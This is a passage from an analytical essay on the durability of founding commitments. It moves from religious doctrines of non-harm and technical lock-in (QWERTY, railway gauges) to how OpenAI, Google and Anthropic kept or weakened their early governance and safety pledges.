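On his deathbed in 1709, Tsunayoshi reportedly asked his heir, Ienobu, to continue the policy. Ienobu began repealing it the same month. Most of the protections for dogs and the restrictions on food disappeared, but the bans on abandoning children, cattle and horses remained. These bans were easier to defend because cattle and horses were valuable and few people objected to protecting children.

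Historians have become more sympathetic to Tsunayoshi. In *The Dog Shogun*, Beatrice Bodart-Bailey argues that his reputation for madness comes largely from samurai writers who resented his rule. If so, his laws may have been less absurd than the stories about them. But the laws still depended on one man's support, whereas Emperor Wu's ban applied to communities of monks and nuns who had already taken vows and could enforce it themselves.

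### Meat and war in Buddhist countries

Buddhism has more than 300 million followers, and most of them eat meat. In recent statistics from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the world average is a little over 40 kilograms of meat per person per year. Among Buddhist-majority countries, Mongolia averages roughly twice that, Thailand about two thirds and Sri Lanka about a quarter. Sri Lankans eat far more fish than meat, so their low figure does not mean they kill few animals.

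In India, 25% of Buddhists told Pew that they were vegetarian, a smaller share than among Indians as a whole. Most Indian Buddhists are Dalits, members of the castes once treated as untouchable, and many come from families that ate meat before converting to Buddhism after 1956, so the lower share does not show that Buddhism makes people eat more meat.

Buddhists have also found ways to reconcile the first precept with war. The *Mahavamsa*, a Sri Lankan chronicle from around the fifth century, tells how King Dutthagamani regretted the many deaths in his war against a Tamil king. Eight enlightened monks comforted him by saying he had killed only one and a half people. They said that one of the dead had taken the five precepts, another had gone only part of the way to becoming a Buddhist, and the rest were unbelievers who counted for no more than animals.

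In 2017 Sitagu Sayadaw, one of Myanmar's most prominent monks, retold this story to army officers while the army was driving Rohingya Muslims out of the country. In 1976 the Thai monk Kittivuddho said that killing communists earned more merit than demerit, and compared it to killing a fish to feed a monk. Both monks used other parts of the same tradition to make exceptions to the precept rather than rejecting it, so the text and the belief survived but protected people outside the group less.

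### Christians before and after Constantine

A doctrine can change even faster when its followers gain political power. Early Christian writers objected strongly to fighting. Around 211 Tertullian argued that a Christian should not be a soldier, and in the 240s Origen wrote that Christians helped the emperor by praying instead of fighting. Ordinary Christians did not always agree, and some were serving in the Roman army by the 170s. Historians disagree about whether the writers objected mainly to killing or to the pagan rituals that soldiers had to perform.

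In 312 Constantine won a battle and credited the victory to the Christian God, and the next year he and his co-emperor legalised Christianity. Within about a century, Augustine was arguing that Christians could fight in a just war, and a law had excluded pagans from imperial service, including the army. The verses telling Christians to love their enemies stayed in the Bible. The church still forbade clergy to fight, much as Buddhists and Jains held their monks to stricter rules than laypeople.

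The Quakers later revived the older position. In January 1661 they told King Charles II that they rejected all wars, and Quaker bodies in Britain still hold this view. The Quakers expelled members who fought or who married outsiders. Their numbers in Britain fell from perhaps 60,000 in the late seventeenth century to under 15,000 by about 1860, when they relaxed the marriage rule. The official belief had lasted more than 250 years by the First World War, but about a third of British Quaker men of military age enlisted.

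### Whether doctrines spread by loosening their demands

These cases seem to suggest that a doctrine of non-harm spreads more widely when it is less strict. Buddhists greatly outnumber Jains, and Christians who accept some wars greatly outnumber Quakers. More people can join a religion that allows them to fish or serve in the army, and a ruler can adopt it without giving up the use of force. Similarly, some constitutions last because later politicians can change them.

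The timing does not fit this reading well. Buddhist monks could eat meat before Buddhism spread across Asia, so the religion did not grow by dropping a ban. In China, the rules for monks became stricter several centuries after Buddhism arrived. Christians may have made up a tenth of the Roman Empire by 300, before Constantine's conversion, so their doctrine on war was not the only thing holding back growth. Gaining power may have led religions to loosen their doctrines, rather than the reverse.

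Jainism may also have become stricter with time. Some early passages appear to let monks accept meat under certain conditions, and the German scholar Ludwig Alsdorf argued in 1962 that monks once did accept it. Many Jains reject this reading and say the words refer to fruit. If Alsdorf was right, today's vegetarian rule comes partly from later generations, not only from the founders.

Demanding practices can also spread beyond the religion that is strictest about them. In Pew's survey, 44% of Hindus said they were vegetarian. That share of the 966 million Hindus in the 2011 census would be about 425 million people, or roughly 100 for every vegetarian Jain. Jains and Buddhists probably helped make vegetarianism respectable among Hindus, but nobody can say how much they contributed. Only 18% of Hindus in eastern India, where Jainism began, are vegetarian, compared with 71% in the north, which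 is not what simple diffusion would predict.

For someone who wants to reduce suffering, a doctrine's value depends on both how many followers it has and how much it changes their behavior. Suppose 5 million strict followers eat 95% less meat than they otherwise would, and 300 million lax followers eat 5% less. If everyone would otherwise eat the same amount, the lax group prevents about three times as much meat-eating. But if the lax doctrine reduces consumption by only 1%, the strict group prevents more. Nobody has measured this reduction for Buddhism, and the difference in meat consumption between Mongolia and Sri Lanka suggests that climate and local farming affect how much meat Buddhists eat more than the first precept does.

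## Keyboard layouts and railway gauges

A religious rule against killing survives only while people keep teaching and obeying it, but a technical standard can last even if nobody cares about it. Most people who type in English use QWERTY, a keyboard layout from the 1870s named after its first six letters, and few of them have thought about whether it is a good one. They use it because they learned on it and because nearly every keyboard they come across has it.

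Economists explain this with increasing returns, which here means that a technology becomes more useful to each user as more people adopt it.

### How early luck can settle a standard

The best-known model is in Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In a simplified version, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two machines, A and B. Half of them get 10 more units of value from A than from B, and the other half get 10 more from B. Each earlier buyer of a machine also adds one unit to its value, because spare parts and trained operators become easier to find.

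At first everyone buys their favourite, and the lead moves back and forth at random. But once A is 11 sales ahead, it is the better purchase even for people who prefer B, so everyone after that buys A. One machine or the other gets that far ahead after 121 purchases on average, and each is equally likely to win. Knowing what buyers want and what the machines cost doesn't help predict the winner. The market can also end up with the worse machine, if A wins but B would have improved faster with use. Arthur stressed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that this can happen even if every buyer chooses rationally.

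The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, shows how much the early choices matter. An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing red is always

P(red) = red balls / all balls

If the first ball is red, the urn now holds two red and one black, so the chance of red rises to 2/3. After another red it is 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice that of three heads in a row from a fair coin. After three draws, the four possible totals (zero, one, two or three reds) each have a probability of 1/4. The possible totals are equally likely after any number of draws, so after a thousand, the urn is as likely to be about 5% red as about 50% or 95%.

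In any one run, though, the share of red soon settles down. Choosing red instead of black on draw number *n* changes the expected final share of red by

1 / (n + 2)

That is 33 percentage points for the first draw, 8 for the tenth and 1 for the hundredth. Someone who could choose the result of one draw should choose the first. This is a simple example of early leverage, but only someone who knows that the drawing has begun and which colour is better can use it.

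Both colours survive in this urn. With stronger feedback, for example if a colour's chance depends on the square of its numbers, one colour eventually makes up almost the whole urn. The economic historian Paul David thought something like this had happened to keyboards.

### David's account of QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who started work on a typewriter in the 1860s. Each key swung a metal typebar up against the paper, and the bars jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged his alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacturing, and its mechanics finished the layout.

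QWERTY did not look secure at first. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs avoided typebars, and some used an "Ideal" keyboard. Its home row, where the typist's fingers rest, held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s and was first adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Because typists could not easily unlearn a layout and manufacturers could change one cheaply, the makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY, and its small early lead grew until it was decisive.

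David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". As evidence, he cited the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and a colleague designed in the 1930s to make touch typing faster. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

### Whether a better keyboard lost

David claimed both that QWERTY lasted because of early events and that it was inferior. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) challenged the evidence that it was inferior. They restated their case for a wider audience in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason*.

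They eventually found a copy of the Navy study in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse, the headquarters of a group that promotes the Dvorak keyboard. In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak and became 75% faster, while 18 who had more training on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the study compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, and the QWERTY typists' average on the first four tests with their average on the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak was also the Navy's leading expert on such studies at the time, reportedly ran this one himself, and owned the patent on the keyboard.

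A 1956 study for the US government by Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reached the opposite conclusion. Ten QWERTY typists needed well over 25 days of practice on Dvorak, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten typists of similar skill given extra QWERTY training. This is good evidence against retraining people who already know QWERTY, although the groups were tiny. It does not show which layout is better for a beginner.

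Dvorak may have a small advantage over QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis cited three ergonomic studies that found it 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster, but they considered this no clear advantage. Kay (2011) replied in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* that even a gain this small would normally help a product beat its rivals unless something prevented people from switching.

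The time it takes to relearn typing could easily outweigh the benefit of switching to Dvorak. Suppose someone types for an hour a day and needs 100 hours of practice to switch. If Dvorak then makes them 5% faster, they save just under three minutes a day and need nearly six years to recover the 100 hours. With a gain of 2.3%, they need about twelve years. People may therefore be right to keep QWERTY, even if everyone would be slightly better off had they learned Dvorak as children.

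Some experimental evidence also supports sceptics of lock-in. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets and found no case of people staying with an inferior product. However, a laboratory market can't easily reproduce a skill that people take months to learn and then use for decades.

### Whether QWERTY won by accident

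In 2011, Neil Kay thought the evidence strongly supported David's other claim, that particular historical circumstances had determined QWERTY's course. But two years later, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, he argued that QWERTY had succeeded on technical merit.

His argument depends on the typebars of the early machines, which hung in a circle. Neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam, and with 26 letters and only 44 bars, some letters had to be neighbours. Sholes seems to have chosen neighbours that rarely occur together in English, such as H and N. Kay tested this on *A Tale of Two Cities*, using the typebar arrangement of an 1896 Remington. With QWERTY, a typist would strike neighbouring bars in succession about once every 860 words. With the Dvorak layout on the same machine, this would happen once every 27 words, and with an alphabetical layout,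 once every 14.

Liebowitz and Margolis had already given another reason to doubt that QWERTY won by luck. They found newspaper reports of many typing contests, and typists on rival machines won some of them. In a popular version of the story, QWERTY won because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist in the world, happened to use it when he won a contest in Cincinnati in 1888. Less than a month later, a typist using the Caligraph, which had a different layout, reached 126 words a minute.

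Galbraith and Kay go further in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) and call QWERTY part of a deliberate business strategy. They read roughly 600 letters and other documents from Sholes, his partner James Densmore and their associates, and found only a few minor references to the keyboard layout, which they take as a sign that the partners were guarding a trade secret. It could equally mean that the partners did not think the layout was very important. In 1872 Densmore wrote that a recent change to the keyboard made "but little or no difference", although it was better for all the machines to be alike.

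Kay's test is good evidence that QWERTY suited the early Remingtons, but it does not explain why people still use it. Typewriters that let typists see what they were typing became dominant from about 1900, and the arrangement of type bars that QWERTY was designed for disappeared. Galbraith and Kay reply that QWERTY also makes good use of alternating hands, and that few people switch even though they can now change a computer's layout for free. But anyone who switches still has to relearn how to type, and still encounters QWERTY keyboards at work or at a friend's house.

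National differences also suggest that history affects which keyboard layout people use. French speakers in France usually type on a variant called AZERTY, while those in Quebec mostly use QWERTY. They share a language and use the same computers, so efficiency is unlikely to explain the difference.

### The width of a mine railway

Railways provide better evidence than keyboards because many countries chose a gauge (the distance between the rails) separately, and they did not all choose the same one. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) traces the most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, to the engineer George Stephenson, who had built early locomotives for coal lines near Newcastle with a gauge of 4 feet 8 inches. The railway magazine *Trains* traces it to a particular mine tramway, the Willington Way.

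Stephenson kept the same width for the Stockton and Darlington Railway, which opened in 1825, and added half an inch for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. The Liverpool and Manchester was the first railway designed only for steam locomotives, and engineers came from abroad to study it. His rivals for the contract had treated the gauge as a new engineering problem and proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert thinks the gauge would almost certainly have been different if they had won.

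Later railways copied Stephenson's gauge so that they could exchange traffic with existing lines. His pupils took it to other countries, and some foreign engineers built their track to fit British locomotives. Somewhat more than half of the world's railway track now uses it. Puffert reports that most railway engineers would prefer a slightly wider gauge for most purposes, but do not think much is lost by using Stephenson's.

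Small events led other regions to adopt different gauges. One of the first railways in Ohio bought a locomotive that another customer had cancelled, reportedly because the railway's promoters liked the whistle. The locomotive was built for a gauge of 4 feet 10 inches, so they laid their track to match, and most of Ohio's railways adopted the same gauge. By the 1860s the eastern half of North America had nine regions with their own standard gauges. In *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, Puffert calculates that in 1865 a train could reach an average of only 18% of the continent's network without meeting a different gauge.

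Puffert also built a computer model to see how much such events could matter. In it, 256 local railways on a square grid open in random order, and each chooses a broad or a narrow gauge. A railway with no neighbours follows its own engineers' preference, while later ones mostly copy the lines they connect to. Once the grid is full, a railway converts if the extra traffic is worth more than the cost.

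In one run, the model produced a broad-gauge network of 160 railways and separate narrow-gauge networks of 81 and 15. The smallest network converted, but most of the other narrow-gauge railways did not, so two standards remained. Puffert then shifted the range of preferences by one ten-thousandth of its width. This led a single railway to choose narrow gauge instead of broad, which joined the two narrow networks, and eventually every broad-gauge railway converted. Puffert calls this a rather dramatic illustration. The real contest in North America was less evenly balanced, because new railways there always chose Stephenson's gauge more often than any other.

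### Moving the rails in two days

Railways in the American South used a 5-foot gauge because Charleston merchants had backed a chain of railways to the Mississippi with that gauge. By the 1880s most of the rest of the continent had converted to Stephenson's gauge or something very close to it, and the southern railways were losing the benefits of through traffic.

No single railway in the middle of the region could easily fix this. Suppose each one earned $100,000 a year from traffic it exchanged with other southern lines, and could earn another $40,000 from the northern network if the gauges matched. A railway that converted alone would gain $40,000 a year and lose $100,000. If they all converted together, each would gain $40,000 a year and pay only for the work. A few lines at the edge of the region, which had more to gain from northern connections, did convert on their own. The remaining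 14 major railways agreed to convert together.

The southern US railways did most of the conversion on 31 May and 1 June 1886, on roughly 11,500 miles of track. Crews had already driven many of the spikes for the new rail position and removed most of the old ones, and workshops had prepared locomotives and wagons. Traffic stopped, and the crews moved one rail three inches inwards. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches matched the Pennsylvania Railroad's and was close enough to Stephenson's for the same trains to use both. Puffert puts the total for 1885 and 1886 at about 15,000 miles, and the cost at about $150 a mile for track and equipment, or a little over $2 million. By 1890 a train could reach, on average, 90% of the continent's network without a change of gauge.

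Sweden reversed a standard in a similar way. Swedes drove on the left, while people in neighbouring countries drove on the right. In a 1955 advisory referendum, about 83% of voters rejected switching to the right, but parliament approved the switch in 1963. Early on 3 September 1967, drivers across the country stopped, crossed to the other side of the road and continued. A gradual change would have been deadly, so the country needed an authority that could set one date for everyone.

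These reversals show that an old, widespread standard can still be fairly easy to replace. The southern railways had few decision-makers, a large shared gain and a low cost of switching. A government could prevent incompatible keyboards by setting a date for everyone to adopt Dvorak, but each person would still have to relearn how to type, for a gain of a few per cent at best.

### What the founders intended

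QWERTY has lasted about 150 years and Stephenson's gauge about 200, so both have outlived most national constitutions. Typists and railways would probably have settled on some common standard whatever happened, but it could easily have been a different one. Which gauge railways chose also seems to have mattered less than whether neighbouring railways chose the same one.

Neither founder was trying to shape the distant future. Stephenson's son told a parliamentary commission that his father had adopted the gauge already in use in his home area rather than proposing a new one. Sholes wanted a machine that worked and sold, and he was not attached to QWERTY. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he kept designing layouts he thought more efficient and applied for a patent on one in 1889, the year before he died.

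People who thought harder about the best design had less lasting influence. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose a 7-foot gauge for Britain's Great Western Railway because he believed it would allow better trains. But Stephenson's network was already expanding, and the Great Western finished converting to Stephenson's gauge in 1892. Dvorak studied typing closely, but he patented his layout more than sixty years after QWERTY. Both cases suggest that timing can matter more than quality. They are less encouraging for anyone who hopes to use early influence well, because the people who acted first had thought little about the long run.

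Australia is an exception, because people there saw the problem coming. In the early 1850s New South Wales persuaded Victoria and South Australia to adopt a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches, then appointed a new chief engineer and switched to Stephenson's gauge. Victoria had already ordered its equipment, so it appealed to the British colonial administration, which refused to intervene. Victoria knew what to ask for but could not make New South Wales comply. Giving the colonies a common gauge would have cost £15,000 to £20,000 in 1853, but by 1913 the estimate was £12.1 million, at least 600 times as much, mainly because the colonies had built much more track and bought more trains. The people running the separate railway systems then argued for decades over how to divide the bill, and the national government did not begin building a standard-gauge network between the state capitals until 1957.

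## Founding commitments of AI companies since 2015

Unlike Stephenson and Sholes, who gave little thought to the distant future, the founders of several AI companies wrote pledges and share structures to control how their companies would behave once AI became powerful. Eleven years is too short to show whether such commitments last for generations, but long enough to show which survived their first financial or competitive pressure. The table lists nine prominent commitments.

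| Company | Commitment | Made | What happened | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Benefit all of humanity | Dec 2015 | Kept, reworded | 11.0 so far |
| OpenAI | Encourage researchers to publish | Dec 2015 | Weakened, Apr 2018 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI | Operate only as a non-profit | Dec 2015 | Dropped, Mar 2019 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI | Stop competing if a safe rival is close to success | Apr 2018 | Kept in the charter, absent from the 2026 principles | 8.7 so far |
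| OpenAI | Keep the non-profit in control | Mar 2019 | Kept in a weaker form, Oct 2025 | 7.7 so far |
| OpenAI | Cap investors' returns | Mar 2019 | Dropped, Oct 2025 | 6.6 |
| Google | No AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Jun 2018 | Dropped, Feb 2025 | 6.7 |
| Anthropic | Let an independent trust elect directors | 2023 | Strengthened in stages, qualified in Oct 2026 | 3.5 so far |
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Sep 2023 | Weakened, Feb 2026 | 2.4 |

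### OpenAI's first ten years

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its backers had committed $1 billion, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

By March 2019 OpenAI had changed its plan and set up a for-profit company, controlled by the non-profit's board. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems needed far more computing power than it had expected, so it would have to invest billions. The company's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict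 with the mission.

OpenAI retreated from openness even sooner. In its 2018 charter, it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings and found that in 2018 the company cut a line about openly sharing its plans.

Even the text of OpenAI's 2015 announcement has changed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced a version in which AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The page on OpenAI's website now lacks the word "safely". The change may only correct a clumsy sentence, but it shows why researchers need copies made at the time.

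Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that OpenAI's tax filings kept the phrase about financial return through the filing for 2023, four years after the company began taking investors' money. The next filing dropped that phrase and all mention of safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, thinks this will make it hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety. OpenAI replied that the new words serve the same goal. The charter gives this reply some support, because its main mission sentence has also lacked the word "safely" since 2018.

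### What two attorneys general preserved

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The non-profit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because OpenAI was legally a charity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), state law makes the attorney general the representative of a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". In October 2025 both officials accepted a revised plan, on conditions that kept several powers and duties:

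- The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- A Foundation committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission.

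*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, calls the restructuring much better than the 2024 proposal but a significant downgrade from the old structure. The mission no longer takes priority in some decisions, such as those about lobbying. The Foundation lost its general control over management and its right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

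The OpenAI Foundation also lost its claim to profits above the cap. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had presented the cap as a safety measure that would remove the incentive to seek unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the new arrangement as a way to raise capital and keep staff. In place of the cap, the Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) argues that the company's success will now pay for the Foundation's charitable work. Not For Private Gain worries that the tenfold target gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. The charitable work is small so far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share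 Rights* (2026) reports about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025% of the value of the Foundation's holdings at the end of that year.

The Foundation's remaining powers matter only if its directors are willing to use them, and all but two of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from one year after the agreement. One of the two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who is not on the company's board. A critic in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the non-profit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The board did fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but it reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

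The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) is still harder to undo than a company policy, because it ends only if both sides consent. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation's powers come from special "Class N" shares, so it can keep control of the company's board even if it sells its 26% stake. But the memorandum lets the Foundation's own board give up those shares.

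A private lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, achieved less. He sued over the company's move away from its original structure, and a jury rejected the case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

### The promise to step aside

An unusual clause in the 2018 charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

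Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five new principles without this clause. He says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He says the company revises its principles because the future is unpredictable and it must update its positions as it learns. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside.

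That goes a little too far, because OpenAI never withdrew the charter and its agreement with California requires the company to publish it. However, Not For Private Gain notes that the clause could be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it is not. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work. The clause has lasted more than eight years on paper, but it is doubtful that anyone could make OpenAI follow it.

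### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. It listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It also said it would adapt its approach as it learned.

In February 2025 Google removed its list of forbidden uses of AI. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The new principles still include international law and human rights, but as standards that human oversight should help the company meet. Human Rights Watch criticised Google for abandoning limits it had set for itself.

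Google employees had obtained the pledge through public pressure, but they had no legal way to hold the company to it. OpenAI's non-profit status gave state officials a reason to intervene when OpenAI tried to change course, but no comparable official was responsible for enforcing Google's principles.

### Anthropic's trust and its stock-market listing

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Its legal purpose is to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In 2023 it gave a special class of shares to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Under the original plan, the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

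Anthropic largely followed this plan, and the Trust gained the right to fill four of seven board seats. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of the four was vacant in October 2026. The Trust's directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 changed who elects the directors in the other seats. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and holders of preferred shares elected one. Under the listing plan, the company's seven founders share 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). That is enough to elect all three directors. The filing creates five classes of common stock, and the company sells only one to the public (Lichtenberg,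 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

The plan also limits the Trust's control over one of its four board seats, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). If the Trust chooses a new director for that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees. The Trust can therefore be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors, one short of a majority.

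These changes protect Anthropic's mission from outside shareholders who want quick profits, but they make it depend more on the founders. Outsiders also cannot judge how secure the Trust is, because its governing agreement is not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls it opaque, and loops suspects that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve it. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) finds "wiggle room" in the listing documents and expects pressure for profits to test the company's promise. That pressure may come soon, since The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the market.

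### Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, was to pause training or delay releasing more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. A second version in October 2024 reorganised the rules around specific dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, about a week before it first released a model under stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders.

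The third version, in February 2026, replaced the promise to pause with a weaker one that depends partly on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that no one would be safer if it paused while less careful companies carried on. It also strengthened its reporting by promising to publish regular risk assessments. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

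Anthropic, like Google, cited competition as its reason. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause would matter only when the company had something to lose by pausing.

### Animals and AI systems

None of these companies' founding missions mentions animals or AI systems. OpenAI's charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Anthropic's legal purpose also refers only to humanity. A director who must put humanity first has no clear duty to prevent the suffering of farm animals or digital minds. This is a serious gap for people worried about suffering risk, because the mission has lasted better than the companies' other commitments.

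Anthropic has addressed both subjects in less formal documents. Its 2023 constitution, a list of principles for training its Claude models, favoured answers that did not imply the AI had feelings. In the January 2026 version, the company treats Claude's moral status as an open question and asks Claude to consider the interests of non-human beings that matter morally. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them.

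These promises are recent and fairly cheap to keep, and Anthropic could withdraw them without asking anyone. They do not yet test Delaney's suggestion that companies will resist welfare measures more once those measures become expensive.

### Two readings of the record

Five of the nine commitments in the table ended or became clearly weaker, after between 2.3 and 6.7 years. Averaging only those five would ignore the ones still in force. Together, the nine lasted about 52 years, so a rough hazard rate is

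h = 5 / 52 ≈ 0.096

or just under 10% a year, which implies a half-life of about seven years. For national constitutions it is about 19. The comparison is loose, because a constitution can survive while individual provisions disappear.

The estimate also depends heavily on which cases are counted. Counting the Foundation's reduced control as a sixth ending would lower the half-life to about six years, while adding two more commitments that have each survived for eight years would raise it to about nine. The sample is small and recent, and its cases were chosen for their prominence. Broken promises attract more news coverage than kept ones, so the sample probably makes commitments look less durable than they are. The endings are also not independent, since the three companies compete with one another and face many of the same pressures.

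Early influence over AI companies may be weak. Later politicians undo what the founders wrote in most constitutions, but at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of the founders who made the promises were still in charge when the companies weakened them. Work done in 2018 to improve the wording of OpenAI's charter or Google's principles probably has little effect now.

The other reading is that the founding period is not over. The Articles of Confederation governed the United States for only eight years before the Constitution replaced them, and a person judging American founding choices in 1789 would have thought them short-lived. OpenAI's 2025 agreement and Anthropic's 2026 share structure have more legal force than the early pledges and may be the choices that last. But this reading is hard to disprove, since its supporters can call any broken commitment a draft, so a fair test needs a date set in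 advance. The reading will look much better if both arrangements are largely intact in 2036, and worse if the companies have rewritten them by 2030.

OpenAI's legal form gives some support to each reading. Its incorporation as a non-profit in 2015 still constrained it ten years later, when it was worth about $500 billion and its leaders wanted to end the non-profit's control. Unlike an ordinary company, it had to satisfy the attorneys general who supervise charities. But the attorneys general negotiated which terms would survive in 2025, rather than the 2015 decision settling it, and they gave up the profit cap and kept the power to halt a release.

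## What makes early choices last or fade

AI companies have kept some of their founding promises for eleven years, and Jains have kept some of theirs for about 2,500 years. The table compares the main cases, and its last column shows how strong the evidence is that the founding choice itself produced what lasted.

| Founding choice | How long it lasted | Evidence that it could have gone otherwise | Match with the founders' aims | Strength of the evidence |
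|---|---|---|---|---|
| National constitutions since 1789 | Half end within 18 years; a few pass 200 | Moderate: countries chose different designs, but not at random | Partial: later politicians rewrite the content | Strong on lifespans, weak on causes |
| US state policies decided by close votes | Half-life of the vote's effect: about 50 years | Strong: a few votes decided them | Close | Strong |
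| Colonial institutions | Up to several centuries | Weak: disease limited where Europeans settled | Partial, in settler colonies | Moderate on direction, weak on size |
| Forced labour in Peru (the mita) | 239 years, and its effects almost 200 more | Strong for villages near the boundary | None: Spain wanted silver | Moderate |
| African slave trades | Mistrust a century after they ended | Moderate: distance from the coast affected exposure | None | Moderate, disputed |
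| Hostility to Jews in German towns | About 600 years in some towns | Weak: the pogroms may only reveal older hatred | No founder | Moderate, disputed |
| Honour code in the American South | Over 200 years, now fading | Moderate: it faded sooner where institutions were stronger | No founder | Weak to moderate |
| Jain vows of non-harm | About 2,500 years | Weak: no comparison group | Close, among few people | Strong on survival, weak on causes |
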